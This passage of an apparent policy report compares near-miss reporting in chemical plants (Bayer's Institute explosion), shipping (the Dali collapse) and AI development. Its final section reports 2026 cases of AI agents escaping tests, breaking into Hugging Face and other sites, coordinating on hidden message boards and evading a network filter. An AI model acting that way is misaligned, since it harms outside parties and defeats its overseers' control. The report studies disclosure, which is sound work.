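When the 5,700-pound vessel burst, it tore north-east through the production unit. The MIC tank, which held almost seven tons that night, lay to the south-west. The steel mesh around the tank stopped smaller debris and shielded the tank from the heat of a fire that burned for more than four hours. The Chemical Safety Board later calculated that the frame holding the mesh gave only marginal protection against an object as large as the vessel. If the vessel had flown the other way and struck just above the top of the tank, it might have broken a vent pipe and released MIC vapour.

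Congressional staff went further than the board, writing that the consequences of a hit on the tank "could have eclipsed" Bhopal (quoted in The Washington Times, 2009). That claim is hard to support, because Edward Markey, a member of the committee, put the Bhopal release at 42 tons, six times what the Institute tank held. But even the board's narrower finding describes a very serious near-miss, because there was a university next to the plant.

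### What the guard at the gate could say

For much of the night, the county's main contact at the plant was the guard at the gate. Bayer's managers had told him to pass on only what the company's incident commander approved. When an operator at Metro 9-1-1, the county's emergency call centre, first reached him, he said he couldn't give out any information. At 11.15 p.m. he suggested the county might want to alert the community, but he didn't say what the danger was.

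Jammed telephone lines explain some of the delay, since the call centre received more than 2,700 calls that night. But the police and fire chiefs of St. Albans, across the river, watched a cloud drift towards their town for most of an hour without learning what was in it. At 11.19 p.m. the county told people near the plant to stay indoors, and about 15 minutes later it extended the advice to some 40,000 residents. The board's report is inconsistent about Bayer's role. According to its narrative, the company recommended shelter for St. Albans at 11.24, but according to its findings, Bayer's operations centre did not notify Metro 9-1-1 of the incident commander's recommendation.

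The incident commander believed that the fire was consuming all the chemicals, and Bayer later reported that no toxic chemicals had escaped. No relevant measurement supported either claim. The emergency staff did not know that the monitors for methyl isocyanate (MIC) in the unit were out of service. Two monitors at the fence were working, but they were more than 800 feet away, were not downwind of the smoke and could not detect MIC. The Chemical Safety Board never established what the smoke contained.

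Kent Carper, president of the county commission, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he would have ordered an evacuation if he had known that pieces of metal weighing up to 100 pounds were flying through the plant. News of the near-miss would therefore have been useful to people outside the plant during the fire, as well as a lesson for later. Michael Dorsey, the state's chief of emergency response for environmental protection, did not get into the plant until after 3 a.m., and only after a colleague threatened to have state troopers arrest people.

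Officials had also complained that Bayer told them too little about a chemical release in December 2007, and the company had promised to do better. Pamela Nixon, an environmental advocate employed by the state, testified that Bayer took two months to describe that release to a community council. She added that in October 2008, two months after the explosion, county emergency staff learned from journalists that an incident involving MIC had occurred at the plant about a month earlier.

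The company's site manager, Nick Crosby, said that events had overwhelmed the guard. Requiring one person to approve every statement can prevent false reports, but it works badly when that person is also directing the firefighting. On this evidence, Bayer's silence that night looks more like poor organisation than a plan to conceal the danger, though its conduct the following year was more deliberate.

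### A port security law and a public debate

The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 protects ports against terrorism. It covered the Institute plant, which stands on a navigable river and ships goods by barge. Companies covered by the law can label documents "sensitive security information", and anyone who receives a labelled document must keep it from the public. The companies decide what to label, although the regulations list 16 categories that qualify.

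By early 2009 the Chemical Safety Board was planning a public meeting in Institute on its preliminary findings. In January a Bayer manager wrote to the Coast Guard, which administers the Act at waterside plants, about how to "possibly discourage them from even seeking this information". The company soon learned that it could not withhold documents from the board. It then claimed that about 2,000 pages it had already handed over were security-sensitive, which would let the board read them but not publish their contents. The pages included operator training records and reports of incidents and near-misses. In February a lawyer for Bayer advised OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, to strike out any reference to equipment involving MIC or chlorine.

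In his written statement for the hearing, Bayer CropScience's chief executive, William Buckner, cited genuine security concerns for claiming confidentiality, but conceded that the claim was also "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate". The debate was over whether Bayer should store less MIC, switch to another process or stop making the chemical. An internal presentation from 13 January 2009 gave only one reason for confidentiality: fear that the board would use the documents to recommend cutting or ending MIC storage. Buckner confirmed this when Representative Bart Stupak asked him about it.

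The security argument had some merit. The police chief of St. Albans told the same hearing that the plant was a potential terrorist target and that someone with bolt cutters could get in from the river. But when the Coast Guard reviewed the Chemical Safety Board's presentation for the public meeting, it asked the board to delete only the time of day when the plant moved MIC between tanks. After consulting the Coast Guard, the board concluded that Bayer's claim had no basis.

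The claim still strained the agency, which had only 37 staff. Bresland testified that it had "just about killed us", and the team working on Bayer had to suspend its investigation of a fatal explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia. In October 2009 Congress changed the law to bar anyone from using the security label to hide a violation, prevent embarrassment or delay the release of information that does not need protection for transport security.

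In the earlier model, much of the risk Bayer faced from disclosure was that neighbours and politicians could demand a different process. DuPont had already adopted one that used MIC as soon as it formed, and Bayer was the last US company to store large amounts. After the accident, Bayer spent more than $25 million on changes that included reducing its MIC stock, and in January 2011 it announced that it would give up MIC altogether. Public pressure was probably only one reason, since the company was also discontinuing the pesticides that required MIC.

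Buckner also said that Bayer had thought the board's questions about MIC went beyond the accident itself. ExxonMobil later raised the same objection in a case that went to court. In February 2015 an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw a piece of equipment weighing about 40 tons to within a few feet of a tank containing hydrofluoric acid, which is also highly toxic. ExxonMobil refused to hand over some documents about the acid, on the grounds that no acid had escaped. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2019. The board may therefore investigate a larger accident that nearly happened, but only as part of its investigation of an actual accident.

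### Which events a US plant must report

If the operators at Institute had noticed the rising temperature at 8 p.m. and cooled the vessel in time, nobody would have been hurt and no chemical would have escaped. Four federal rules might apply to such a near-miss.

| Rule | Trigger | Who learns of the event |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety rule | The event caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | The firm, and the regulator if it asks |
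| Release notification | More than a set quantity of a listed substance escapes | National Response Center, state and local officials |
| Accident history filed with the EPA | A release causes death, injury, significant damage, or evacuation or sheltering nearby | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Chemical Safety Board's rule of 2020 | A release causes a death, a hospital admission or at least $1 million of property damage | The board, within eight hours |

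Only the process safety rule would cover the cooled vessel. As with the stuck valve, the firm would have to investigate but would not have to send its findings to the regulator. An OSHA inspector can ask for them, but inspections were a weak check at the Institute plant. OSHA cited the plant in 2005 for poor hazard analysis but did not verify that Bayer had corrected the problem. Both OSHA and the EPA had inspected the plant before the explosion without finding or correcting all of its serious faults.

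The firm also decides whether an event "could reasonably have" led to a catastrophe. A plant that regards a blocked vent as a nuisance is unlikely to investigate it under this rule. Investigation may not be enough either. Investigators of the 1993 explosion identified the danger of bypassed interlocks, but operators were still bypassing them 15 years later.

Plants must notify officials of a release even if it causes no harm. The reporting threshold for MIC is only 10 pounds, so a small leak that blows away harmlessly can count. This duty is the nearest US equivalent to mandatory reporting of chemical near-misses, but it does not cover events in which the last safeguard holds and nothing leaks. West Virginia added a deadline in 2009, requiring plants covered by the EPA's risk management rule to telephone a state emergency centre within 15 minutes of establishing that an emergency has occurred.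 Nixon reported a maximum fine of $100,000.

The 1990 law that created the Chemical Safety Board also required it to write a reporting rule. The board began operating in 1998 and asked for public comments on a possible rule in 2009, but took no further action. It learned of accidents mainly from news reports and calls to the National Response Center. Air Alliance Houston and three other campaign groups sued in 2017, and in February 2019 a federal judge in Washington ruled the delay unreasonable and gave the board a year to issue a rule. The board did so in February 2020. The rule covers only releases with severe consequences, because those are the ones the law directs the board to investigate, so a company would not have to report a vessel that was cooled a minute before it would have exploded.

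The Trump administration's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed closing the board by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA, but Congress funded it for that year. If the board closed, firms would still have to investigate their own near-misses, but the chemical industry would lose an investigator that is separate from the regulators. At Institute, the board criticised both Bayer and the two agencies that had inspected the plant.

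The EPA's risk management rule has changed with each administration. The 2017 version would have made firms look for the root causes of near-misses as well as accidents. The EPA withdrew that requirement in 2019. It brought back root-cause analysis in 2024, but only for accidents serious enough to enter the firm's accident history. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule. None of these versions would have required firms to report to the EPA a near-miss in which nothing escaped.

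### Europe asks governments to pass on near-misses

The European Union's main law on major chemical hazards is the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town where a plant released dioxin in 1976. A plant must report a major accident to its national authority. The government must then notify the European Commission if the accident meets any of several numerical criteria, such as one death, €2 million of damage inside the plant, or the escape or burning of at least 5% of a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance. For MIC, 5% of the threshold is 7.5 kilograms.

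Another European test takes the number of people told to leave or stay indoors for more than two hours and multiplies it by the number of hours. An event qualifies if the result is at least 500. At Institute, about 40,000 people stayed indoors for roughly two and a half hours, which gives about 100,000, so the event would have qualified even if both workers had survived.

Under the directive, governments should also notify the Commission of near-misses that fail the numerical tests but have "particular technical interest" for preventing major accidents. The directive does not define a near-miss, and each government decides which ones meet that description. Governments may not learn of some near-misses, because the directive does not clearly oblige a firm to report them to its authority. It does require the firm to have an internal procedure for reporting near-misses, especially those in which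 protective measures failed, and it requires authorities to inspect promptly after serious near-misses.

The Commission keeps the notifications in eMARS, a publicly searchable database that omits the names of the firms. It has collected a little over a thousand reports since the early 1980s, most of them about accidents. The directive covers about 12,000 plants in the EU, so even if every report were a near-miss, there would be only about one a year for every 500 plants, far too few to estimate how often near-misses happen. The reports are more useful to engineers studying how a particular kind of failure unfolded.

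### Why plant staff do not write near-misses down

All these rules depend on somebody inside the plant first recognising a near-miss. For *Near-Miss Incident Management in the Chemical Process Industry* (2003), James Phimister and three colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed more than 100 people at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical plants. They divided the handling of near-misses into seven stages, from noticing an event to checking that someone has carried out the remedy. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so even a plant with excellent investigators learns nothing from an event that nobody reports.

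Phimister and his colleagues found that workers held back from reporting near-misses for several reasons, including fear of blame, extra work, doubts about management's commitment and confusion over what counted as a near-miss. They recommended a broad, simple definition and an easy way to report. Their study is a good guide to where such programmes fail, but they did not test whether plants that adopted their advice later had fewer accidents.

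In *Biases in incident reporting databases* (2004), Tjerk van der Schaaf and Lisette Kanse looked more closely at one reason near-misses go unreported. They had noticed that the near-miss database at a Dutch chemical plant contained very few mistakes that operators had corrected themselves. So they asked operators there to keep diaries of such events over several weeks, and to say whether they would have reported each one to the plant's scheme and, if not, why.

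The diaries contained the kind of event that was missing from the database. Operators had mostly left these events unreported because they saw nothing to learn from them, or because they had fully corrected the mistake and no consequences remained. Fear and shame mattered little. The study was small, the plant's reporting scheme was already well established, and operators who are afraid of their managers may be less willing to keep a diary for researchers. Even so, the study suggests that many near-misses can go unreported even when a safe harbour removes the threat of punishment. The finding fits Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

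A plant loses valuable information this way. If an operator at Institute had once caught an overheating vessel in time, a record of it might have shown that the plant was relying on one alert person instead of the interlock.

### Sharing among firms that contribute

Firms can also learn from each other without involving a regulator. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, in response to Bhopal, and many large chemical and oil companies belong to it. The centre runs a confidential database in which member firms describe accidents and instructive near-misses. The centre removes details that would identify the company or site before sharing a report with other participants.

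A firm has to contribute reports to gain access, which makes it less tempting to stay silent and rely on what others report. The rule is less effective at eliciting reports of the most embarrassing events, because a firm can meet its obligation with mild ones and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. The database has gathered several hundred reports since the 1990s, far fewer than the thousands that American pilots send to NASA each month.

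The centre also publishes the *Process Safety Beacon*, a free monthly page for plant workers that explains one accident or hazard at a time. It brings some lessons to people who cannot see the database. But the industry generally does not publish its near-misses. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for measuring process safety, which many chemical firms also use, sorts events into four tiers. The top two cover actual releases and are meant for public reporting. The third, which includes near-misses in which a safety system had to act, is for firms' internal use.

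Confidential sharing of this kind would have done little for Institute. Other firms could have learned from Bayer about weak heaters and bypassed interlocks, but no other US company still stored MIC in bulk. The plant's neighbours had the greatest interest in knowing how close the vessel came to the tank, but they are not eligible to join such a scheme.

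## Shipping: the Dali's blackouts and reporting to the ship's own company

On 25 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost all electrical power twice while tied up in the port of Baltimore. Nobody was hurt, and the crew restored power. Early the next morning, on its way out to sea, the ship lost power twice more and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six men who had been repairing its road. One of the blackouts in port had the same cause as one of the later blackouts.

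International shipping rules direct crews to report such events to the company that runs the ship. US law also requires ships to tell the Coast Guard about hazardous conditions, and prosecutors say the Dali's operator broke this law.

### Two blackouts at the dock and two on the river

Grace Ocean of Singapore owned the Dali, and Synergy Marine, also of Singapore, crewed and operated it. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first blackout in port to a crew member who closed an exhaust damper by mistake during maintenance, which stalled the only running generator. A second generator started automatically but failed after about five minutes for lack of fuel pressure, because its fuel came from a "flushing pump" that someone had to restart by hand after any loss of power. By then the crew had reopened the damper, and the first generator came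 back on.

Between these two blackouts, the electrician switched the ship to its other transformer, which had not been used for at least seven months. He said this was common practice in the industry. Nobody knew that a wire controlling one of that transformer's circuit breakers was loose. A misplaced label had kept the wire from going fully into its socket when the shipyard built the Dali.

At 1.25 a.m. on 26 March the wire lost contact and the breaker opened. The ship lost its lights, its steering and the pumps that cooled the main engine, which then shut down automatically. The crew restored power in 58 seconds, but the engine stayed off. The flushing pump had also stopped, and someone would have had to go down two decks with a flashlight to restart it. About a minute later the generators ran short of fuel and the ship lost power again. It hit the bridge at about 1.29.

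The Dali had other fuel pumps, which restarted automatically. The crew had not used them for at least seven months, because they thought the pipes contained fuel that broke emissions rules in some areas and might also contain bacterial growth. The previous chief engineer estimated that cleaning the system would take a few days and said he had been too busy to do it.

### What the crew and the company had on record

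Some information about the pump reached the company. In January 2024 the previous chief engineer told fuel supply representatives in an email, copied to Synergy's technical manager for the ship, that the normal pumps were shut off and the generators ran permanently on the line fed by the flushing pump. Synergy's inspection reports from August 2023 and February 2024 included photographs of the flushing pump but no comment on it, and the pump was not on the inspectors' checklist. Staff ashore could also watch data from the ship's machinery in real time and were in touch with the crew at least once a day.

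The NTSB concluded that Synergy's managers did not know how the crew was using the pump, and that the company's oversight was inadequate because it had not stopped the practice. Prosecutors allege that Synergy did know. According to the Justice Department's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, they also accuse the ship's technical superintendent, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, of lying when he told the NTSB that he was unaware of the practice. The NTSB based its conclusion about what managers knew at least partly on what Synergy's staff told it, so that conclusion would be much weaker if a jury found that Nair had lied.

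On the evening of 25 March, after that day's two blackouts, the crew tested the steering and logged it as satisfactory. Shortly after midnight, a harbour pilot came aboard and asked about the ship's condition. The master said it was in good working order. The master may have believed this, since the power was back and the crew had an explanation for each blackout. But a pilot who knew about the blackouts might have asked what caused them, or kept the tugs alongside as far as the bridge.

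### Did anyone have to tell the Coast Guard?

A US regulation, 33 CFR 160.216, requires a ship's owner, agent, master, operator or person in charge to notify the Coast Guard immediately of a hazardous condition on board. This includes any condition that "may adversely affect" the safety of a vessel, bridge, structure or shore area, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The duty applies to foreign ships in US ports as well as American ones.

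Under that definition, the case for reporting the pump is stronger than the case for reporting the blackouts. A blackout of a few minutes at the dock is an event, and the cause of the first one was gone once the crew reopened the damper. The reliance on a pump that could not restart itself was a continuing condition that existed before the ship reached Baltimore. The second blackout showed that a brief loss of power would lead to another within minutes.

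Karthikeyan Deenadayalan, the chief engineer at the time of the accident, has admitted that he should have reported the pump. Husch Blackwell's *Chief Engineer Admits to a Criminal Violation* explains that the pump had no backup and could impair the ship's recovery from a loss of power. The Maritime Executive's *US Completes Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Dali's Chief Engineer* dates his failure to report it to the ship's arrival, so the offence he admitted did not depend on the blackouts in port.

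When the Justice Department announced the charges, its official Adam Gustafson alleged that Synergy's employees "didn't investigate or report those blackouts as required" (Gustafson, in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Adam Gustafson of ENRD Announces Charges*). He did not say whether they should have reported to the company, the Coast Guard or both. The NTSB found that the blackouts did not come from defective equipment and did not materially affect the ship's ability to go to sea. The finding helps Synergy, but the board was deciding what caused the accident, and a condition can be hazardous under the Coast Guard's definition even if the ship can sail.

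A report on 25 March could have led to an inspection, and an inspector who heard about that day's second blackout would probably have asked about the fuel pump. Finding the loose wire would have been much harder, because the ship had thousands of similar connections. After the accident, investigators and the shipbuilder's engineers needed most of April to trace the fault. The first blackout on the river might therefore have happened anyway. The NTSB and the prosecutors differ on how much the second blackout on the river mattered.

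| Question | NTSB's findings | Prosecutors' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the power fail a second time on the river? | The flushing pump did not restart automatically | The same |
| What caused the crash? | The loose wire, which led to the loss of propulsion and steering | With the proper pumps, the ship would have recovered in time to pass safely under the bridge |
| Did managers ashore know about the pump? | No, and their oversight was inadequate | Yes, and they concealed it |
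| Did the blackouts in port matter? | They did not impair the ship's ability to sail | They were a warning that employees failed to investigate or report |

One difficulty with the prosecutors' claim about the crash is that the main engine had already shut down in the first blackout. With the proper pumps, the ship would probably have kept power to its lights and steering pumps, but the NTSB found that the crew could not steer effectively without the engine turning the propeller. A trial would have to settle whether the crew could have restarted the engine in time.

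### The court cases in 2026

A federal court unsealed the indictment on 12 May 2026. It charges two Synergy companies and Nair with conspiracy, failing to report a hazardous condition, obstructing the NTSB's investigation, making false statements and causing the six deaths. Prosecutors also allege that other Synergy ships used flushing pumps in the same way. The NTSB had confirmed at least one such ship. The Daily Record's *Key Bridge case* (2026) put the number at two, and CBS News' *Criminal trial set for October for operator of ship* later put it at three.

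Synergy called the allegations "baseless" and accused the government of criminalising an accident, according to Riviera's *US files criminal charges in 2024 Baltimore bridge collapse*. The two companies pleaded not guilty to a revised indictment on 31 July. Their trial is due to begin on 4 October 2027. Nair was not in the United States when the judge set the date. Prosecutors have not charged Grace Ocean.

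Deenadayalan's agreement with prosecutors, filed in June, suspends his case until June 2029. Prosecutors will then drop the case if he has kept to the terms, which include supervision and asking permission to leave the country.

Most of the civil claims are over. The federal government settled in 2024 for more than $100 million. Maryland settled with the two companies for $2.25 billion, in a deal announced in April 2026, and the families of the dead have settled too. On 25 August Judge James Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims, relying on a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars claims for economic loss by people whose own property was not damaged. Businesses that lost income when the port closed get nothing from the ruling. The Daily Record's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026) notes that Baltimore City may still sue over a water main under the river, and Baltimore County over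 its waterways and shoreline.

The ruling limits how much a shipping company can lose in an accident, which weakens its financial reason to learn from near-misses. Even so, $2.25 billion is far more than a ship's owner would lose by spending a few days in port to clean some pipes. But the delay was certain, while the accident must have seemed very unlikely.

### Reporting to the company

The International Safety Management Code applies to most large ships that trade between countries. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted it in 1993, and it became compulsory in stages from 1998. Section 9 requires procedures for reporting accidents, hazardous situations and departures from the rules to the company, which must investigate them and prevent a recurrence. It does not require the company to pass these reports to any government, so a company can comply fully while nobody outside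 it learns of a near-miss, much as with the US chemical rule.

Reporting under the Code depends on the crew recognising that something is reportable. Synergy's safety manual covered fuel management but did not mention the flushing pump. Each new crew learned to run the engine room from its predecessors' handover notes, old emails and maintenance records, and two successive chief engineers found the pump in use and kept using it. The NTSB criticised the Code for addressing problems only after something has gone wrong. Unlike aviation's equivalent standard, the Code does not require companies to assess the safety of a change before making it. Such a rule might have prompted someone to ask how the generators would get their fuel after Grace Ocean altered the fuel system in 2020. In June 2025 the IMO began a comprehensive review of the Code.

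The IMO issued more detailed guidance on near-misses in 2008. The guidance defines a near-miss as a sequence of events or conditions that could have caused a loss, such as injury, pollution or damage to the business, where only "a fortuitous break in the chain" prevented the loss. This definition suggests that luck must have saved the ship, but the guidance also gives an example of care, in which a crew member double-checks a valve and finds a wrong pressure reading. It also recommends a just culture, which is more cautious than the "no-blame culture" of the IMO's 2001 circular.

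Whether the Dali's blackouts in port were near-misses under this definition depends on what counts as luck. The ship was tied up, so it was in little danger of hitting a bridge. But the maintenance happened to take place before departure, and the same fuel failure in a narrow channel could have been disastrous. To see the blackouts as a serious danger rather than a nuisance, an engineer had to consider what would happen if the power failed again under way, not just what might have happened at the dock.

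### The flag state

Every ship trading internationally is registered in a country, its flag state, which is responsible for enforcing the international rules on board. Many flag states delegate the inspections to classification societies, private bodies that also set technical standards for ships. Japan's ClassNK certified the Dali on behalf of Singapore, its flag state. After the accident, ClassNK said its rules would not have allowed the flushing pump to supply fuel to the generators. The certificates showed that Synergy had a system for reporting hazards, but the crew had not treated this use of the pump as a hazard to report.

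Owners choose the flag, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. If one country required companies to hand over their near-miss reports and fined those that did not, some owners could register elsewhere. Synergy alone managed 55 ships under five flags. A flag state that wants more information therefore has to weigh it against the risk of losing ships. The IMO's code on investigations limits this competition by requiring flag states to investigate accidents that involve a death, the loss of a ship or severe pollution, but it lets them ignore near-misses.

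The Dali's owner and operator were both based in Singapore, the country whose flag it flew, so this was not a case of an owner seeking a lax registry abroad. The countries a ship visits can also inspect it, and rules such as the Coast Guard's requirement to report hazardous conditions apply whatever the flag. But port visits are short. Singapore's port authority said that the Dali had passed an inspection in a foreign port in September 2023. According to the NTSB, the crew was probably already relying on the flushing pump by then.

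### Confidential schemes for seafarers

A seafarer who doesn't trust the company can write to a voluntary scheme instead. CHIRP Maritime, run by a British charity, has taken reports since 2003. It extends a programme that began in British aviation. Reports are confidential but not anonymous. If the seafarer agrees, CHIRP's staff can raise the problem with the company or a regulator. Industry advisers discuss the report with identifying details removed, and CHIRP publishes the lessons in a newsletter.

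The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, has run the Mariners' Alerting and Reporting Scheme (MARS) since 1992. The scheme publishes accounts of accidents and near-misses every month, without naming people or ships, and keeps them in a free database. MARS is mainly a way for mariners to learn from each other, whereas CHIRP also tries to get individual problems fixed.

Neither scheme can promise immunity. A seafarer who writes to CHIRP gets only confidentiality, whereas an American pilot who writes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System may escape a fine. A report to either scheme would not satisfy the duty to notify the Coast Guard. Confidentiality is also harder to keep at sea. A ship like the Dali has one chief engineer and one electrician, so a description of an engine-room fault may be enough for the company to guess who reported it.

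The United States has no national near-miss reporting system open to any mariner, like the one NASA runs for pilots. The Coast Guard and the Maritime Administration planned one in the late 1990s but never launched it. More recently, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics has worked with the Maritime Administration on SafeMTS, which confidentially collects near-miss data from companies that volunteer to take part. This may help those companies learn from each other's near-misses, but it depends on what their crews report to them.

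### Even accidents go unreported

Nobody knows how many maritime near-misses go unreported, but researchers have estimated the number of unreported accidents by comparing databases. Suppose, for example, that a maritime authority has records of 60 accidents and a commercial database has 40, of which 24 appear in both. The authority has recorded 24 of the 40 accidents in the commercial database, or 60%. If the two sources are independent, the authority has probably recorded 60% of all accidents, so the true total is about 100.

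The two databases are not fully independent. A ship fire that lasts three days appears in both, but a minor grounding may be missing from both. This overlap makes reporting look more complete than it is, so the 60% is best read as an upper limit.

*Under-reporting of maritime accidents* (Psarros, Skjong and Eide, 2010) compared Norwegian records in this way and estimated that the Norwegian Maritime Directorate had received reports of at most 41% of accidents, and that Lloyd's Register Fairplay's commercial database contained at most 30%. *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases* (Hassel, Asbjørnslett and Hole, 2011) extended the comparison to several flag states for 2005 to 2009. Its upper limits on the share of accidents reported ranged from 14% to 74% depending on the flag, and on average about half of all accidents went unreported. Even if every accident had reached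 at least one of the two sources, only a few flag states would have come close to complete reporting, at up to 94%.

Some of the gap may be due to differences in how each source defines an accident. But a fivefold difference between flag states is hard to explain that way alone, which suggests that the flag affects what authorities learn. Near-misses are easier to keep quiet than accidents, so they probably go unreported even more often.

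### Fear of dismissal and quotas for reports

For *Sociological factors influencing the practice of incident reporting* (2012), Syamantak Bhattacharya studied two shipping companies, interviewing both managers and seafarers. He found that seafarers withheld reports from their own company because they were afraid of losing their jobs. Many work on contracts of a few months, so a company can get rid of someone without dismissing him by not hiring him again. A written promise of a just culture offers little protection against that, because the seafarer would struggle to prove why he wasn't rehired.

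Two companies are too few to represent the industry, and the fear may be weaker where seafarers have permanent jobs or strong unions. Van der Schaaf and Kanse found that fear mattered little at the Dutch chemical plant. Job security is a plausible reason for the difference, though neither study tested it.

Managers who receive few reports sometimes set a quota for each ship. Bhattacharya found that quotas increased the number of reports without giving managers better information. An engineer who must report three near-misses by the end of the month can send in an oily step, a missing glove and a badly stowed ladder, none of which will embarrass anyone. Reporting that several colleagues have been running a fuel system wrongly for months is far riskier. The quota also makes the count useless as a measure of safety, because every crew reports roughly the number required.

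A company could instead check its crews' reports against the ship's data. Software can easily detect a total loss of power, and an automatic alert, like the one that might have helped after Lion Air flight 043, would have given Synergy's office a reason to call the ship on 25 March.

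## AI: how developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had a much more detailed record of the agents' actions but did not connect the agents with the intrusion until 20 July.

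Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than twenty other cases in which agents had gone beyond the limits their developers set. Some were more than six months old. As with the Dali's fuel pump, the evidence was often already in the companies' own records, but nobody had looked at it or understood it.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents working on separate tasks could leave each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The people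 leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

The events of May and early July were near-misses compared with the intrusion that followed. As at Babcock & Wilcox after the Davis-Besse event, some staff at OpenAI had seen the danger, but the people who could have acted on it had not. The outage also had an obvious repair, so once the service was running again, the security team had little reason to look for a larger problem.

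OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, the company monitored much of its other work but not these tests. The estimate may be too optimistic, because by August OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors.

An alert about unusual use of credentials finally reached OpenAI's staff on 19 July. They linked it to the Hugging Face incident the next day, and the company notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. The disclosure was quick, but it is unclear from this case whether OpenAI would have disclosed the incident if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Hugging Face had already published its own account and was investigating, so the chance of independent detection, as used in the earlier model, was already high.

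### Four dates for each event

| Event | Happened | Detected | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: intrusion at Hugging Face | From 11 July | By Hugging Face, by 16 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | Found it first; OpenAI made contact by 21 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | Spring | By OpenAI, date not given; by outside researchers, by 4 September | Not given | By researchers and the press, early September |
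| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By OpenAI, August | 10 September | By Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| OpenAI: payment from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | By OpenAI, September | Not given | By OpenAI, mid-October |
| OpenAI: unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September | By OpenAI, within 15 minutes | Not given | By OpenAI, late September |
| Anthropic: intrusions at three organisations | From April | By Anthropic, July | Not given | By Anthropic, 30 July |
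| Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | January | By Anthropic, August | By 9 September | By Anthropic, 9 September |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa applications | May and August | By Anthropic, date not given | By October | By Anthropic, October |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | By Anthropic, late September | Early October | By Anthropic, October |

Most of the delay in disclosing these incidents came before anyone at the developer knew about them. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Philadelphia's police criticised the delay of roughly two months in telling them about the false tip (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), but Anthropic told them soon after finding it. The Medicare case is harder to excuse, since OpenAI knew in August and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

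A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, like the 72-hour limit in European aviation, would have brought the Medicare notice forward but would hardly have sped up disclosure of the January intrusion. It would also have made almost no difference at Davis-Besse, where only a duty to inspect could have led to earlier disclosure of the hole in the reactor lid.

Detection can be fast when monitors are running. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a network filter and contacted a public chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

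### What prompted the disclosures

Outsiders also exposed OpenAI's next large case after Hugging Face. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its officials had known about it and decided not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

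Reuters, drawing on six independent investigators, soon reported that the agents had used ten more websites in a similar way. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* lists a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers among them. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public. All these agents left traces on other people's computers, but an agent that breaks a rule inside the developer's own network leaves outsiders nothing to find, much like the valve that an operator closed by hand.

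The Australian government, which was the affected party, made the Medicare incident public. On 24 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had entered a portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files as well as public ones. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that pays health and social benefits. OpenAI took 84 days from the breach to notify the agency, and the government waited another two weeks before telling the public. It may have needed that time to secure the portal and work out which files the agents had reached. After notifying the agency, OpenAI could no longer control when the incident became public, because the recipient of a private notice can publish it.

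A day later OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It did not consider any of these actions breaches. The same day it confirmed 53 instances of agents posting ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that Albanese, who had already asked OpenAI for an explanation, said the American cases showed "dozens" of instances of unauthorised access.

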